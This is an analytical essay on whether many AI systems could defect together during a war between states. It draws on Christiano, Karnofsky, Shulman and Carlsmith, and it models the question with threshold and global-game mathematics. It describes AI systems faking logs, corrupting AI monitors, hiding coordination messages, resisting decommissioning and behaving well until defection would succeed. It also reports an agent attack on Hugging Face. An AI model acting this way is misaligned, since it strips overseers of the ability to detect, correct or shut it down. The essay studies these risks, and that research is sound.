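# Could many AI systems defect together during a geopolitical crisis?

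## What the scenario claims and the terms it uses

Joint defection is a hypothetical loss of control in which many AI systems turn against the people they work for at about the same time. In the geopolitical version, a crisis between states triggers it. Suppose two states are days from war over a blockade. On both sides, AI systems route fuel and ammunition, keep the power and telephone networks running, place most stock exchange trades and run parts of the air defence, while other AI systems monitor them for errors. Officials have stopped reading routine reports because they are watching the border. In one country, a logistics system starts diverting fuel to the data centres it runs on and files reports that show nothing unusual. The monitoring system that should raise the alarm does not. Across the border, two trading systems move money into accounts that no person controls. When other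 systems detect that nobody has corrected any of this, they stop following instructions too. Within a week, both governments are issuing orders that have no effect.

Joint defection would be a form of loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research on general-purpose AI, defines as scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would be an active loss of control because the systems themselves would undermine oversight. Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand over so many decisions that oversight lapses without any resistance from the systems. Some experts find the extreme scenarios implausible, and others think them likely enough to prepare for. Views on joint defection fall roughly into three camps. One holds that it is a likely form for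 an AI catastrophe to take. Another thinks that competition and deterrence would cause the damage whatever goals the AI systems had, and a third doubts that AI systems would ever defect together.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the scenario in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He called it "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together, either for a shared reason or because one failure sets off the next. In March 2021 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, about processes that keep running whichever agents carry out their steps. Christiano returned to the scenario in a February 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. In July 2026, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*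 (2026), some 700 AI agents at OpenAI joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI released its own 37-page account in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### The five conditions

To defect, for an AI system, is to act against the people or body it works for in order to gain or keep influence or reward. Defection is joint when many systems do this at about the same time, whether or not they have agreed to. For the scenario to happen as told above, five things have to be true:

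1. AI systems jointly hold so much power that people could not restore control if enough of them defected.
2. Many of those systems are misaligned, which is to say that they pursue something other than what their developers and users intend.
3. The misaligned systems behave well for as long as defection would fail.
4. A crisis between states changes that calculation.
5. One defection makes others more likely.

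Whether AI systems meet the condition about power depends on how much people have handed over to them, not on the systems' motives. In the world Christiano describes, AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. Christiano expects AI systems to be capable of a collective takeover even in the futures he is hopeful about, and his hope rests on their not attempting one. He thought that if all the AI systems of early 2023 had turned on humanity at once, "we'd probably be OK". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of advanced AI agents were still rare, but were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. The required share is the fraction of AI-run power that must defect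 for the defection to succeed. It need not be a majority, and a small share might be enough if it included the monitoring systems.

Joint defection requires the first three of the five conditions. The fourth, a crisis between states, is not strictly necessary, because systems could also defect together during another kind of emergency. *What failure looks like* gives a natural disaster and a serious cyberattack as alternatives. The last condition is not always needed either. If a crisis alone were enough to make every misaligned system defect, they would all do so at once, without one defection triggering the next.

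The five conditions are correlated. A flaw in one widely used model would make many systems misaligned at once, and would also make them more likely to react to a crisis in the same way. Multiplying the five conditions' probabilities together as if they were independent will therefore probably give a number that is too low.

### How a system could come to be misaligned

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends it to pursue. In wartime it matters which party is meant. A targeting system that faithfully serves one government is aligned to that government and is not defecting, however much harm it does to the other. Alignment is also separate from control. A misaligned system may remain under control if the safeguards around it are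 good enough, so misalignment alone is not a catastrophe.

It also comes in degrees. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes models that exploit a loophole or conceal information to advance some objective, and places the worst current cases in this category. The most extreme models it describes have a lasting objective that is incompatible with human control. Studies have not shown that any deployed frontier model has such an objective. Joint defection may not require one. A system that pursued only a high score on its current task could still defect in a crisis if it could tell that nobody would be able to lower its score.

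Researchers usually give two accounts of how a capable system might end up misaligned, and both start from how developers train it. Developers let the system act, measure the results, turn the measurements into a score called the reward, and adjust the system to act in ways that score higher.

In one account, the system learns to corrupt the measurements. This is a form of reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that scores well without achieving what the developers wanted. Christiano arranges the possibilities from mild to extreme. A system might flatter the person who grades it. It might write code that passes the grader's simple tests without working properly, produce false logs that hide its errors, or replace the software people use to inspect a server. At the extreme, AI systems collectively disempower humanity, after which nobody can revise a score. The milder tricks are risky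 for a system that seeks reward, since people may discover them and lower its score. A low score can teach the system to stop cheating, or to cheat only where nobody would catch it, and Christiano thought it unclear which of these training would produce.

The other account is often called deceptive alignment. In this account, the system picks up an unintended goal during training, then behaves well so that it reaches deployment with that goal intact. A system can easily pick up the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That agent wasn't hiding anything, but the worry is that a more capable system could work out that its developers would change it if it scored poorly. Almost any goal would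 then give it a reason to score well until training stopped.

Either way, the system could behave just like an aligned one before the crisis, which makes the second and third conditions hard to test. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that bear on loss of control. They rated the evidence for reward hacking and for strategic deception "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, which they distinguish from a probability. The third condition also depends on situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, because the system has to recognize when defection would fail. Uuk and colleagues found the evidence for situational awareness slightly negative on balance, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. These findings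 conflict less than they seem to, because spotting a test is a narrower skill than the self-knowledge that some of the reviewed studies tried to measure. Uuk and colleagues also say that the grade for situational awareness depends more on the scoring method than the grade for any other property. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Influence, equilibrium and common cause

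An influence-seeking system is one whose behaviour tends to expand its own control over resources or decisions, whatever its final goal. Influence here includes more than skill at persuading people. *What failure looks like* gives organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as examples. The usual reason for expecting this behaviour in AI is that resources, survival and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective, so a system that pursues its goal hard enough will tend to secure them. The term describes only what a system does, so a system can be influence-seeking without craving power or having any inner experience.

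A world is unipolar if one AI system, or the actor who uses it, dominates all others, and multipolar if several share power. Joint defection is a multipolar scenario, so explaining it requires the idea of an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which no participant gains by departing alone. In the textbook example, the same bank with the same depositors can be in either of two equilibria. Depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money while they expect the others to leave theirs in, but if they expect a run, they gain nothing by waiting. Christiano sees "two different equilibria" among AI systems too, one in which they all obey because the others would defeat any system that defected alone, and one in which they all defect because the others are defecting. The conditions about crisis and contagion are claims about what could move the world from obedience to defection.

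Systems can fail together in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a cascade, each defection or failure makes the next one more likely. A common cause is something that several systems share and that can make them all fail alike. For AI, this might be a training method or a base model, the large general model that developers adapt into many products. Hammond and colleagues point out that software agents are easy to duplicate, so a single costly training run can produce millions of running copies. Two hostile states could in principle be running copies of the same model, in which case their systems would share every flaw even though the politics were multipolar.

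Neither mechanism requires the systems to conspire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that systems with the same models, data or instructions can produce correlated errors without any coordination. It also sets a fair standard for claims that a single act could cause many other failures. Anyone making such a claim should specify the act, how the failure would spread, and which barriers would have to fail.

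### Accidents, coups and takeovers by one system

While it is happening, joint defection might be hard to tell from an ordinary accident. One of Critch's stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a "flash war". Two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's arsenals and set them to retaliate automatically, one of the systems malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. Neither system acts against its operators to gain anything, but people still lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption by AI can be enough to cause this, even if no AI gains control. *What failure looks like* distinguishes joint defection by its aftermath, in which powerful influence-seeking systems are still running and people probably cannot get rid of them. But the cascade of failures it describes also includes systems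 that break down only because conditions have become too different from those they were trained in, and those are accidents by any reasonable definition. A real event would probably include both defections and breakdowns, and the proportions would matter because sturdier engineering helps against breakdowns but does much less against systems that are waiting for a chance to defect.

In a human coup that uses AI, the systems obey one person, such as a general, a head of government or the chief of an AI company, and that person ends up in power. In joint defection, no person's orders account for what the systems do, even if some people take their side. The two are hard to tell apart when somebody has secretly trained a ministry's defence system to serve someone else, which is called a hidden loyalty. This would look exactly like defection to the ministry, but it belongs with human coups because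 the system is doing what a person intends.

The older picture of AI catastrophe has a single system that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. Such a system needs no allies and need not wait for a war. In joint defection, no system could win alone, so each one's prospects depend on what the others do, and the others can stop it. A thousand instances of one model in a thousand government offices could be counted as one system or as a thousand. It makes sense to count them separately as long as each acts on its own information and its success depends on what the rest will do. If they were so tightly coordinated that there was no uncertainty about what the rest would do, the event would be a takeover by one system running in many places.

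## The case that AI systems would defect together once a crisis makes it possible

Christiano argues that an ordinary training run could eventually lead to a government whose orders have no effect. In this scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence, and AI systems take over most of the work of monitoring other AI systems. Society comes to depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from a catastrophe than from behaving well. Most of this argument is in the second part of *What failure looks like*. In the 2023 talk, Christiano also explained why the systems would defect at the same time.

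The first part of the essay describes a slower decline in which AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, while those measurements become less accurate guides to what people care about, such as actual safety. Christiano thought the sudden failure would begin in that world, where officials already have a poor idea of what is going on.

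### Why training might not weed out influence-seeking

When developers train a large model, they in effect try out an enormous number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and refine the ones that score well. Christiano expected this search to reach policies that understand the world well enough to plan. A policy that pursues the intended goal will score well, but so will one that seeks influence, because developers release, copy and trust systems with good scores. Developers therefore can't tell from the scores alone which kind of policy they have.

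In *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often the search would turn up influence-seeking policies. He worried because a great many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. Developers modify successful policies little by little, however, so they might arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano thought this reassurance might not last, because if a capable system still had a slightly wrong idea of its goal, a small step towards seeking influence could raise its score as much as a small correction to the goal. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

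This shows only that training might fail to remove influence-seeking. If both kinds of policy score equally well, the proportion of influence-seeking systems depends on which policies training reaches more easily. Selection starts to favor influence-seeking later, when people decide which systems to trust. If they give more power to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain power. Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to game whatever standard people applied, so a careless test of good character could do more harm than no test.

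### What systems learn when developers catch them

A system that grabs for influence too early will usually fail, and its developers will train it not to try again. This may teach it either to behave or to avoid getting caught. Developers can punish only the attempts that they survive and can correct, so the training data will contain many small attempts that ended badly for the system and no large attempt that succeeded. The system could learn from these examples never to misbehave, or to misbehave only when it will win.

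An audience member at the talk asked whether AI systems might take over one country first, such as North Korea. Christiano answered that it would depend on what goals the systems had learned. Systems that only wanted to control their own computer for thirty seconds would cause strange local failures, which would be excellent evidence of a problem. He saw a danger that developers would use these failures as examples of what not to do, and that the systems would learn "if we're going to do something bad, it's got to be bigger".

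Holden Karnofsky made the same point with a story about theft in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes, 2023). Companies tell AI systems to find profitable trading strategies, and some of the systems break into other people's bank accounts instead. The companies train them not to, and reports of theft become rare. But in the story, the systems have learned to steal only when nobody will ever find out, or to wait until they can team up with other AI systems and disempower people, after which they can take far more. One character cites the fall in incidents as proof that a larger model would be safer still, and another replies that the systems may just have become more patient. Karnofsky compares the difficulty to that of King Lear, who had to judge how his daughters would treat him after he gave them power by how they behaved while he still held it.

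Ajeya Cotra, who has directed grants for technical AI safety research, was more pessimistic about this kind of training. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, Cotra expected that AI would eventually take over if companies kept training more powerful systems on human feedback and automated rewards, even if they tested for unintended behaviour and trained it away. Cotra didn't think a takeover was inevitable, because people might become worried enough to switch to a different method.

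Joshua Clymer (2025) proposed the opposite hypothesis, that training against the misbehaviour developers catch will generally remove it. A model might need new abilities to become robustly sneakier, and in Clymer's experience new abilities take many training steps to instil, while a model's inclinations change faster. This is less reassuring now that models regularly recognize tests. In an October 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin told Cotra that research had "kind of borne out" Cotra's earlier warning that models trained out of bad behaviour also learn to hide it. Still, hiding a shortcut on a task is very different from behaving well for years until a war begins.

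### AI systems as each other's police

For a while, people would catch many of the systems that misbehaved. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that defences against influence-seeking, which he calls "immune systems", work only while the defender has some advantage in knowledge over the influence-seeker. Once AI systems can outthink human inspectors, the inspectors have to be AI systems too. Developers then face the same problem in training the inspectors, since an honest inspector and an influence-seeking one can both score well. Influence-seeking systems might also compromise an inspector and use it to gain more influence.

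Christiano expected AI systems to do most of the monitoring because decisions would come too fast for people, and because the parties to a conflict often make it complicated on purpose. He didn't think this was bad in itself, since good AI systems also keep bad ones in check in his hopeful scenarios, but in those scenarios people rely on them only once they have grounds for confidence. According to Cotra, the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all gave AI systems a growing part in safety work by the time of the interview with 80,000 Hours. Cotra thought that checking everything the systems produce would slow progress, but that stopping before people have good reason to trust the results would give the systems the power to take over.

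The monitoring also runs on computers that an AI system might break into. In June 2023 the researcher Carl Shulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that this made computer security critical. A system that controlled the servers could rewrite the software that records its behaviour, retrains it and restricts what it does on the internet. People might keep receiving reports that all was well long after they had lost the ability to intervene. Shulman also pointed out that many safety schemes rely on one AI system to police others. If all of them were interested in a takeover, they could act at the same moment and none would stop another.

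### The point of no recovery

Early in Christiano's story, influence-seeking systems gain influence by earning money for their owners, giving sensible policy advice and looking harmless. Occasionally, one fails badly. An automated company runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defends itself when officials try to decommission it. People understand in general terms that there is a danger, but they can't tell how large it is, and reducing it would be expensive. So they repair the damage and grow more dependent on the systems.

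Eventually, people would be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. They could reach this point without any visible sign and without any change in the systems' goals. Before then, a system that defected would lose its position, because people would restore order and replace it. Once they can't restore order, an influence-seeking system would gain more by trying to secure control after the catastrophe than by keeping good standing with institutions that may not survive.

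In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky argued that AI systems could be impossible to defeat because of their numbers, even if none was cleverer than a person. He imagined the first AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can do remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky based the estimate on a forecasting report by Cotra and assumed, for the sake of argument, that the copies would coordinate against people. If they did, spreading AI among many companies and governments would not protect anyone, because all the AI systems together would still oppose all the people.

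A commenter under *What failure looks like* questioned this assumption, arguing that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police each other and strengthen the safeguards. The commenter added that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this is unlikely unless the leaders have strong ways to coordinate and hold one another to a plan.

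Another commenter replied that systems might prefer a catastrophe if they expected people to take back their influence otherwise, or if they could seize people's property in the confusion. The commenter added that strong coordination might not be necessary, since many military commanders in China's warlord era became warlords without firmly agreeing to do so. The commenter thought most of today's leaders refrain from coups because a coup would not get them anything they want, which gives little reassurance about systems that seek influence. The first commenter ended up uncertain, but thought joint action would be difficult for systems with about as much power as today's companies and fairly easy for systems with as much power as countries.

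### Two equilibria and the routes between them

In the talk, Christiano compared these systems to people in a revolt or coup. A colonel who hates the regime obeys it while he expects the other colonels to arrest him for rebelling, but joins a coup once he expects them to join too, even though his opinion of the regime hasn't changed. An influence-seeking AI system would be in the same position, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of loyalty. Karnofsky used the same comparison in Cold Takes to explain why warning signs might not help much, since people in civil wars and revolutions start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

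The easier it would be for AI systems to take over, the less stable their obedience is. If a takeover would need nearly all of them, a few defections give the rest no reason to follow, but if a small number would be enough, a handful of defections could show all the others that a takeover could now succeed. The situation can therefore become less stable as AI systems gain power, even if their goals get no worse.

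Christiano described three ways the systems might move from obedience to defection. His most prominent example was an external shock, such as a hot war. Fighting makes it harder for people to detect problems and intervene, and it gives cover for strange behaviour. Many systems would also see a large war at once, so they could all revise their expectations without communicating.

People could also lose control gradually. A few systems might judge that a takeover will probably succeed and start behaving strangely. That would make the world look less orderly, leading more systems to conclude that people are losing control. Each would then begin to break down its own small part of the world and seize its own source of reward.

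Lastly, AI systems might tell each other when to defect. Shulman told Patel that this would be hard to prevent. AI systems could encrypt their messages, or embed information that only another AI system would understand in public web pages and scientific papers.

In a February 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described what scenarios in which many AI systems defect at once still have to explain. If the systems coordinate, how do they do it, and why would they want to, when systems with different values would have to share whatever they gained? They might do better to make a deal with a group of people who kept a real share of power. If the systems defect independently, why do they all do so within a short period? A long gap would let people deal with one defection before the next. A war would help explain the timing, but not why the systems would be willing to share.

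Carlsmith thought that the default path to superintelligent AI leads to what he calls a "global vulnerability condition", in which people keep power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because active efforts to restrict them succeed. He was much less sure that the systems would have sufficient reason to try to take power. A system that might fail has to weigh how bad failure would be, what it would have to do along the way, and how well it would fare if it behaved.

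Even Shulman, who takes the danger seriously, told Patel that AI conspirators would face an "astonishingly difficult" task. Training pushes AI systems towards the answers people rate highest, and people would give very high ratings to an answer that exposed a conspiracy. If developers asked for a plan to suppress a robot rebellion, the systems would have to produce one that looked good, a constraint no human plotters have faced. But AI systems would also have advantages, since they run on computers and computer security is much weaker than physical security.

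### Why the first such failure would probably come in a crisis

Christiano gives two reasons in *What failure looks like* for expecting an unrecoverable catastrophe to begin during a conflict between states or some other emergency. First, dependence on AI grows slowly, while society's ability to recover drops whenever something else goes badly wrong, so people would probably first become unable to recover when they were already in trouble. Second, a crisis can start a chain of failures. A few automated systems go wrong in response to a local shock and make it worse, which takes other systems further from the conditions they were trained in. Frightened people start failing at their jobs too.

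The argument about timing assumes that influence-seeking systems act as soon as they could win. A patient system might prefer to wait while people built more robots and factories for it to take over. Shulman discussed this possibility with Patel and saw reasons for some systems to move early, since a later generation of models might replace them or people might uncover them while they waited. If many systems are competing, the least patient could determine when the defection starts, provided that enough others followed.

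If Christiano is right, keeping the peace would only postpone the danger. In the discussion under the essay, he was reluctant to describe the outcome as a robot army defeating a united humanity, partly because that description makes unity and stability "seem like a solution rather than a stopgap". He expected failure soon after it became possible, by some easier means than winning a clean war.

Rivalry between states could also create much of the dependence. Shulman told Patel that governments which distrusted each other might approve huge automated industries and armies, because a major power without them would be helpless against one that had them. A country with a lead of a year or two can hold back more safely, but the temptation to go ahead grows as its rivals catch up. Misbehaving AI systems could exploit the same rivalry by offering advanced technology to a state that had fallen behind,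 in return for servers and robots that the AI systems would control. When Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept, Shulman answered that each government might fear that another would.

None of this requires violence. *What failure looks like* includes a variant in which armies, police forces and government offices become so automated that human control depends on a complicated system. Military leaders issue an order and find that no person or machine carries it out. They panic, but any response has to go through the same automated systems. Influence-seeking systems might even stay within the law throughout, or get their way by manipulation. This variant doesn't need a crisis, but leaders are most likely to give orders they have never given before during one, so that is a likely time for them to discover they have lost control.

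### Christiano's predictions and his confidence

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano predicted that if people were good at stopping small failures early, they might get no medium-sized warnings before the large one. This is hard to check because we would also expect a quiet period if the theory were wrong. A run of medium-sized failures wouldn't settle the matter either, since it might only mean that people had been bad at stopping the small ones.

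The 2023 predictions are easier to test. Christiano said that if the problem was real, there was "a very good chance" of fairly compelling demonstrations in the laboratory, so a continuing lack of them would count against the theory. He thought wild behaviour outside the laboratory was very likely, such as an AI system disabling the server it ran on, but he would have been surprised by anything as unmistakable as AI systems taking over a country. He also doubted that people would respond strongly to milder events, and predicted that they would not give up on language models if one threatened to murder a user's family.

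Christiano called the talk's conclusions speculative and put their likelihood at "tens of percent", but found it very plausible that the evidence would show the talk to be "just crazy talk". In the 2019 discussion, his median expectation was that people would solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that the chance of a forcible AI takeover was one in four or one in five, depending on the day. That estimate covers any forcible overthrow of the world's governments by AI, with or without a crisis between states. In the 2000s Shulman might have said 10%, partly because there seemed to be much more time to prepare.

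## When one defection leads to others: a worked model

Christiano's comparison with a coup depends on the claim that a few defections could change what all the other systems do. Sociologists and economists have modelled the same problem for riots, bank runs and revolutions since the 1970s, and two of their standard models show when the claim would be true. Those models are about people, and the numbers in the AI examples below are illustrative, so the examples show how joint defection could happen but not how likely it is.

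### A chain of thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) wanted to know why one crowd riots and another goes home. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. Joining gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter, so the threshold marks the point where the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. For an AI system, the threshold would be the number of other systems that have to defect before defecting looks worthwhile.

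Suppose 100 AI systems have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The system with threshold 0 defects even if no other system has. Its defection is enough to make the system with threshold 1 defect, and those two defections are enough for the system with threshold 2. The chain continues until all 100 have defected.

If the threshold of a single system is raised from 1 to 2, the first system still defects, but each of the others needs at least two defections before it will act, so no others defect. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, and no realistic test of the systems' dispositions would distinguish the two populations.

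Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Newspapers would describe his first crowd as radicals and his second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost the same. The operators of the second set of AI systems could make a similar mistake. They would find one faulty system and 99 that had behaved perfectly, and could not see that all 99 would defect if enough others did.

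In general, let F(r) be the share of systems whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r has defected so far, a share F(r) will have defected after the next round. The process stops when F(r) = r.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but thresholds that follow a bell curve give equally abrupt results. Granovetter took 100 people with an average threshold of 25 and varied only the spread. With a standard deviation below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above that value, nearly everyone does, because a wider spread includes more people with very low thresholds. If the same model is applied to AI systems, an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12 lead to about four defections, while an average of 26 and a standard deviation of 14 lead almost every system to defect. Developers who made their systems slightly more loyal on average, but also more varied, could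 therefore make joint defection more likely.

Luck also affects whether defection spreads. Granovetter imagined a large city in which thresholds are evenly spread, and crowds of 100 that form at random. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so roughly half produce at most one rioter. He also calculated that if each incident had a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, the chance of ten incidents passing without one would be only 35%. A world that had come through several crises without a joint defection might therefore have been lucky.

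These chains break easily, which counts against the scenario. In the simple model, everyone sees and responds to everyone else. When Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which people paid more attention to their friends than to strangers, the riot of 100 usually shrank to one rioter. The crowd with the missing threshold rarely had more than five or ten rioters. AI systems in separate ministries and companies may see little of each other's behaviour, and a chain that depends on every link would probably stop early.

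Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that a little randomness makes cascades much more reliable. They let simulated people act against their own thresholds, with an average error rate of 3%, and drop out after joining. With thresholds around Granovetter's critical spread, only about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly, but all of them did within 25 rounds when people made errors. Groups of 1,000 needed about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. The errors could even start a cascade in a group with too few instigators, because somebody joined by chance and others followed.

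AI systems may be closer to the large, error-prone groups, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and thousands of copies may be running at once. But in the simulation, nobody arrests the people who join by mistake. If operators shut down each system that defected by chance before the others could react, these defections would not add up.

### Why the participants would be surprised too

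In both of Granovetter's crowds, no one can see how willing people are to riot until they act. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He argued that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. Their silence makes the opposition look weaker still, which keeps others silent. A minor event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can then bring a few people into the open, and their example brings out more.

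The Iranian revolution was Kuran's main case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. In December 1978, a month before the Shah left, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after his permission to stay in France ran out in April. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. People there had hidden their antipathy to their governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

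If misaligned AI systems hid their inclinations from their overseers, they would usually be hiding them from each other as well. Neither people nor AI systems could then infer from a long calm how many systems would join a defection, so a defection would be harder both to start and to predict. Copies of the same model might be an exception because, unlike an Iranian in 1977, a system that knows it has thousands of copies can estimate their inclinations from its own.

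Kuran also assumed that people find pretending unpleasant, so they switch sides only when the rewards for switching outweigh their private convictions. He used this to explain why some of the Shah's supporters held out, at great risk, even after his fall. In an earlier theory by Gordon Tullock, convictions play no part, and people change sides as soon as they benefit from it. Aligned AI systems would resemble the Shah's holdouts. A misaligned system without any commitment to its operators would switch as soon as it benefited, as in Tullock's theory, and a population of such systems could change sides faster than people do.

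### A game with a single cut-off

In the threshold model, systems can watch others defect before they decide. In a crisis, they might have to choose at about the same time and guess what the rest will do. Economists study this problem with global games, in which each player has slightly different information about the situation and cannot see the other players' choices. Carlsson and van Damme introduced these games in 1993. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) sets out the theory and applies it to bank runs and currency attacks. The version below uses the payoffs from *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), which applies them to coups.

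Suppose there are many AI systems, each with a negligible part of the total power. The defection succeeds if the share of systems that defect is at least T. A system that defects gains b if the defection succeeds and loses k if it fails. A system that does not defect gets 0 either way.

If every system knows T exactly, and T is above 0 and no greater than 1, there are two equilibria, one in which every system defects and one in which none does. A system that defects gets b rather than 0 if all the others defect, but loses k if none of them do. Christiano described these two equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one the systems will be in.

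Suppose that no system knows T exactly. Each has its own estimate, equal to the true value plus a small random error. Before making its estimate, each system treats every value of T as equally likely (a flat prior). The two equilibria then reduce to one, in which each system defects if its estimate is below some value x*, and the defection succeeds if the true required share is no higher than some value T*. Two conditions determine T*.

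The critical-mass condition is that when the true required share is exactly T*, just enough systems defect:

share of estimates below x* when the true value is T* = T*

The indifference condition is that a system whose estimate is exactly x* expects the same from defecting as from staying put. If p is the probability it gives to success, then:

pb − (1 − p)k = 0, so p = k/(b + k)

To connect the two, consider how such a system works out p. The defection fails if the true value is above T*, which means that the system's own error is smaller than x* − T*. But that is also the condition for any system to have an estimate below x* when the true value is T*. The two probabilities are therefore equal, and by the critical-mass condition both are T*. The chance of success is 1 − T*, so:

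1 − T* = k/(b + k), which gives T* = b/(b + k)

Systems defect when T is below the cut-off T*. If the errors are very small, nearly every system defects below the cut-off and almost none do above it.

Morris and Shin give a simple way to reach the same answer. A system at the cut-off can't tell whether its estimate is among the highest or the lowest, so it treats every share of defectors, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that at least a share T will defect is then 1 − T, and defecting is the better choice if (1 − T)b is greater than Tk. Morris and Shin point out that this crude rule also gives the right choice for systems away from the cut-off, even though their beliefs about the others would be different.

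The result is partly reassuring. The misaligned systems would all be better off defecting together whenever T is 1 or less, but over much of that range they hold back because each would risk defecting with too few others. If the gain and the loss are equal, they hold back whenever success requires more than half of them to defect.

### A crisis in numbers

Suppose that in peacetime each system gains 1 from a successful defection and loses 9 from a failed one, and that success requires 30% of the systems to defect. The cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. The required share is three times the cut-off, so the systems obey.

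A crisis might change two of these numbers. Operators busy with a war may be slower to find and retrain a system that misbehaves, which could cut the loss from 9 to 3. They may also have fewer people to take over from the machines, which could cut the required share from 0.30 to 0.20. The table shows each change separately and then both together. The expected payoff is a system's average payoff from defecting if it considers every share of defectors equally likely.

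| Situation | Loss k | Cut-off T* | Required share T | Expected payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 9 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −2.0 | Obedience |
| Only the loss falls | 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.2 | Obedience |
| Only the required share falls | 9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1.0 | Obedience |
| Both fall | 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.2 | Defection |

Neither change alone is enough, so a government that tested its safeguards against each one separately would pass both tests and still be vulnerable to the two together. The systems' goals and the gain from success are the same in all four rows.

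The example assumes that a crisis moves both numbers in the dangerous direction. A real crisis might also lead people to disconnect systems or monitor them more closely, which would have the opposite effect.

### Where AI systems would break the assumptions

The most serious mismatch is that the model assumes no system is large enough to affect the outcome, whereas copies of one AI model might all decide alike. If a family of copies ran 35% of the relevant systems and success required 30%, the family could succeed without any others. Its members would have no reason to fear defecting alone, and the cut-off would no longer matter, however heavy the punishment for failure.

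A smaller family could still make it easier for others to defect. Suppose it ran 20% of the systems and success required 30%. If the remaining systems were sure that the family would defect, only one in eight of them would have to join, because they would need to supply 10 points out of their 80. With the peacetime loss of 9, they would hold back, because one in eight is above the cut-off of 0.10. With a loss of 3, they would join even if success still required 30%. Morris and Shin mention a similar extension of their currency model, which adds one large speculator to the many small ones.

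If all 100 systems were copies with the same threshold, and it was above zero, none would defect, so the population would look safe. A crisis that lowered the shared threshold to zero would make all of them defect at once rather than one after another.

Systems also differ in power. Kuran gave each person a weight, so that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. An AI system that monitors others might deserve a large weight. In the second population of 100, the chain stopped after one defection. If that first system were powerful enough to count as two, the two systems with a threshold of 2 would also defect, and the chain would continue until all 100 had defected. The number of misaligned systems would therefore be a poor guide to the danger unless we also knew which jobs they do.

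The single cut-off also depends on each system having some private information. Morris and Shin show that several equilibria can return when public information is precise compared with private information. In the coup version of the game, there is certain to be only one equilibrium if the standard deviation of the private errors is no more than about 2.5 times the square of the standard deviation of the public uncertainty. If private estimates of T are typically off by 0.05, public news accurate to within about 0.14 could bring both equilibria back.

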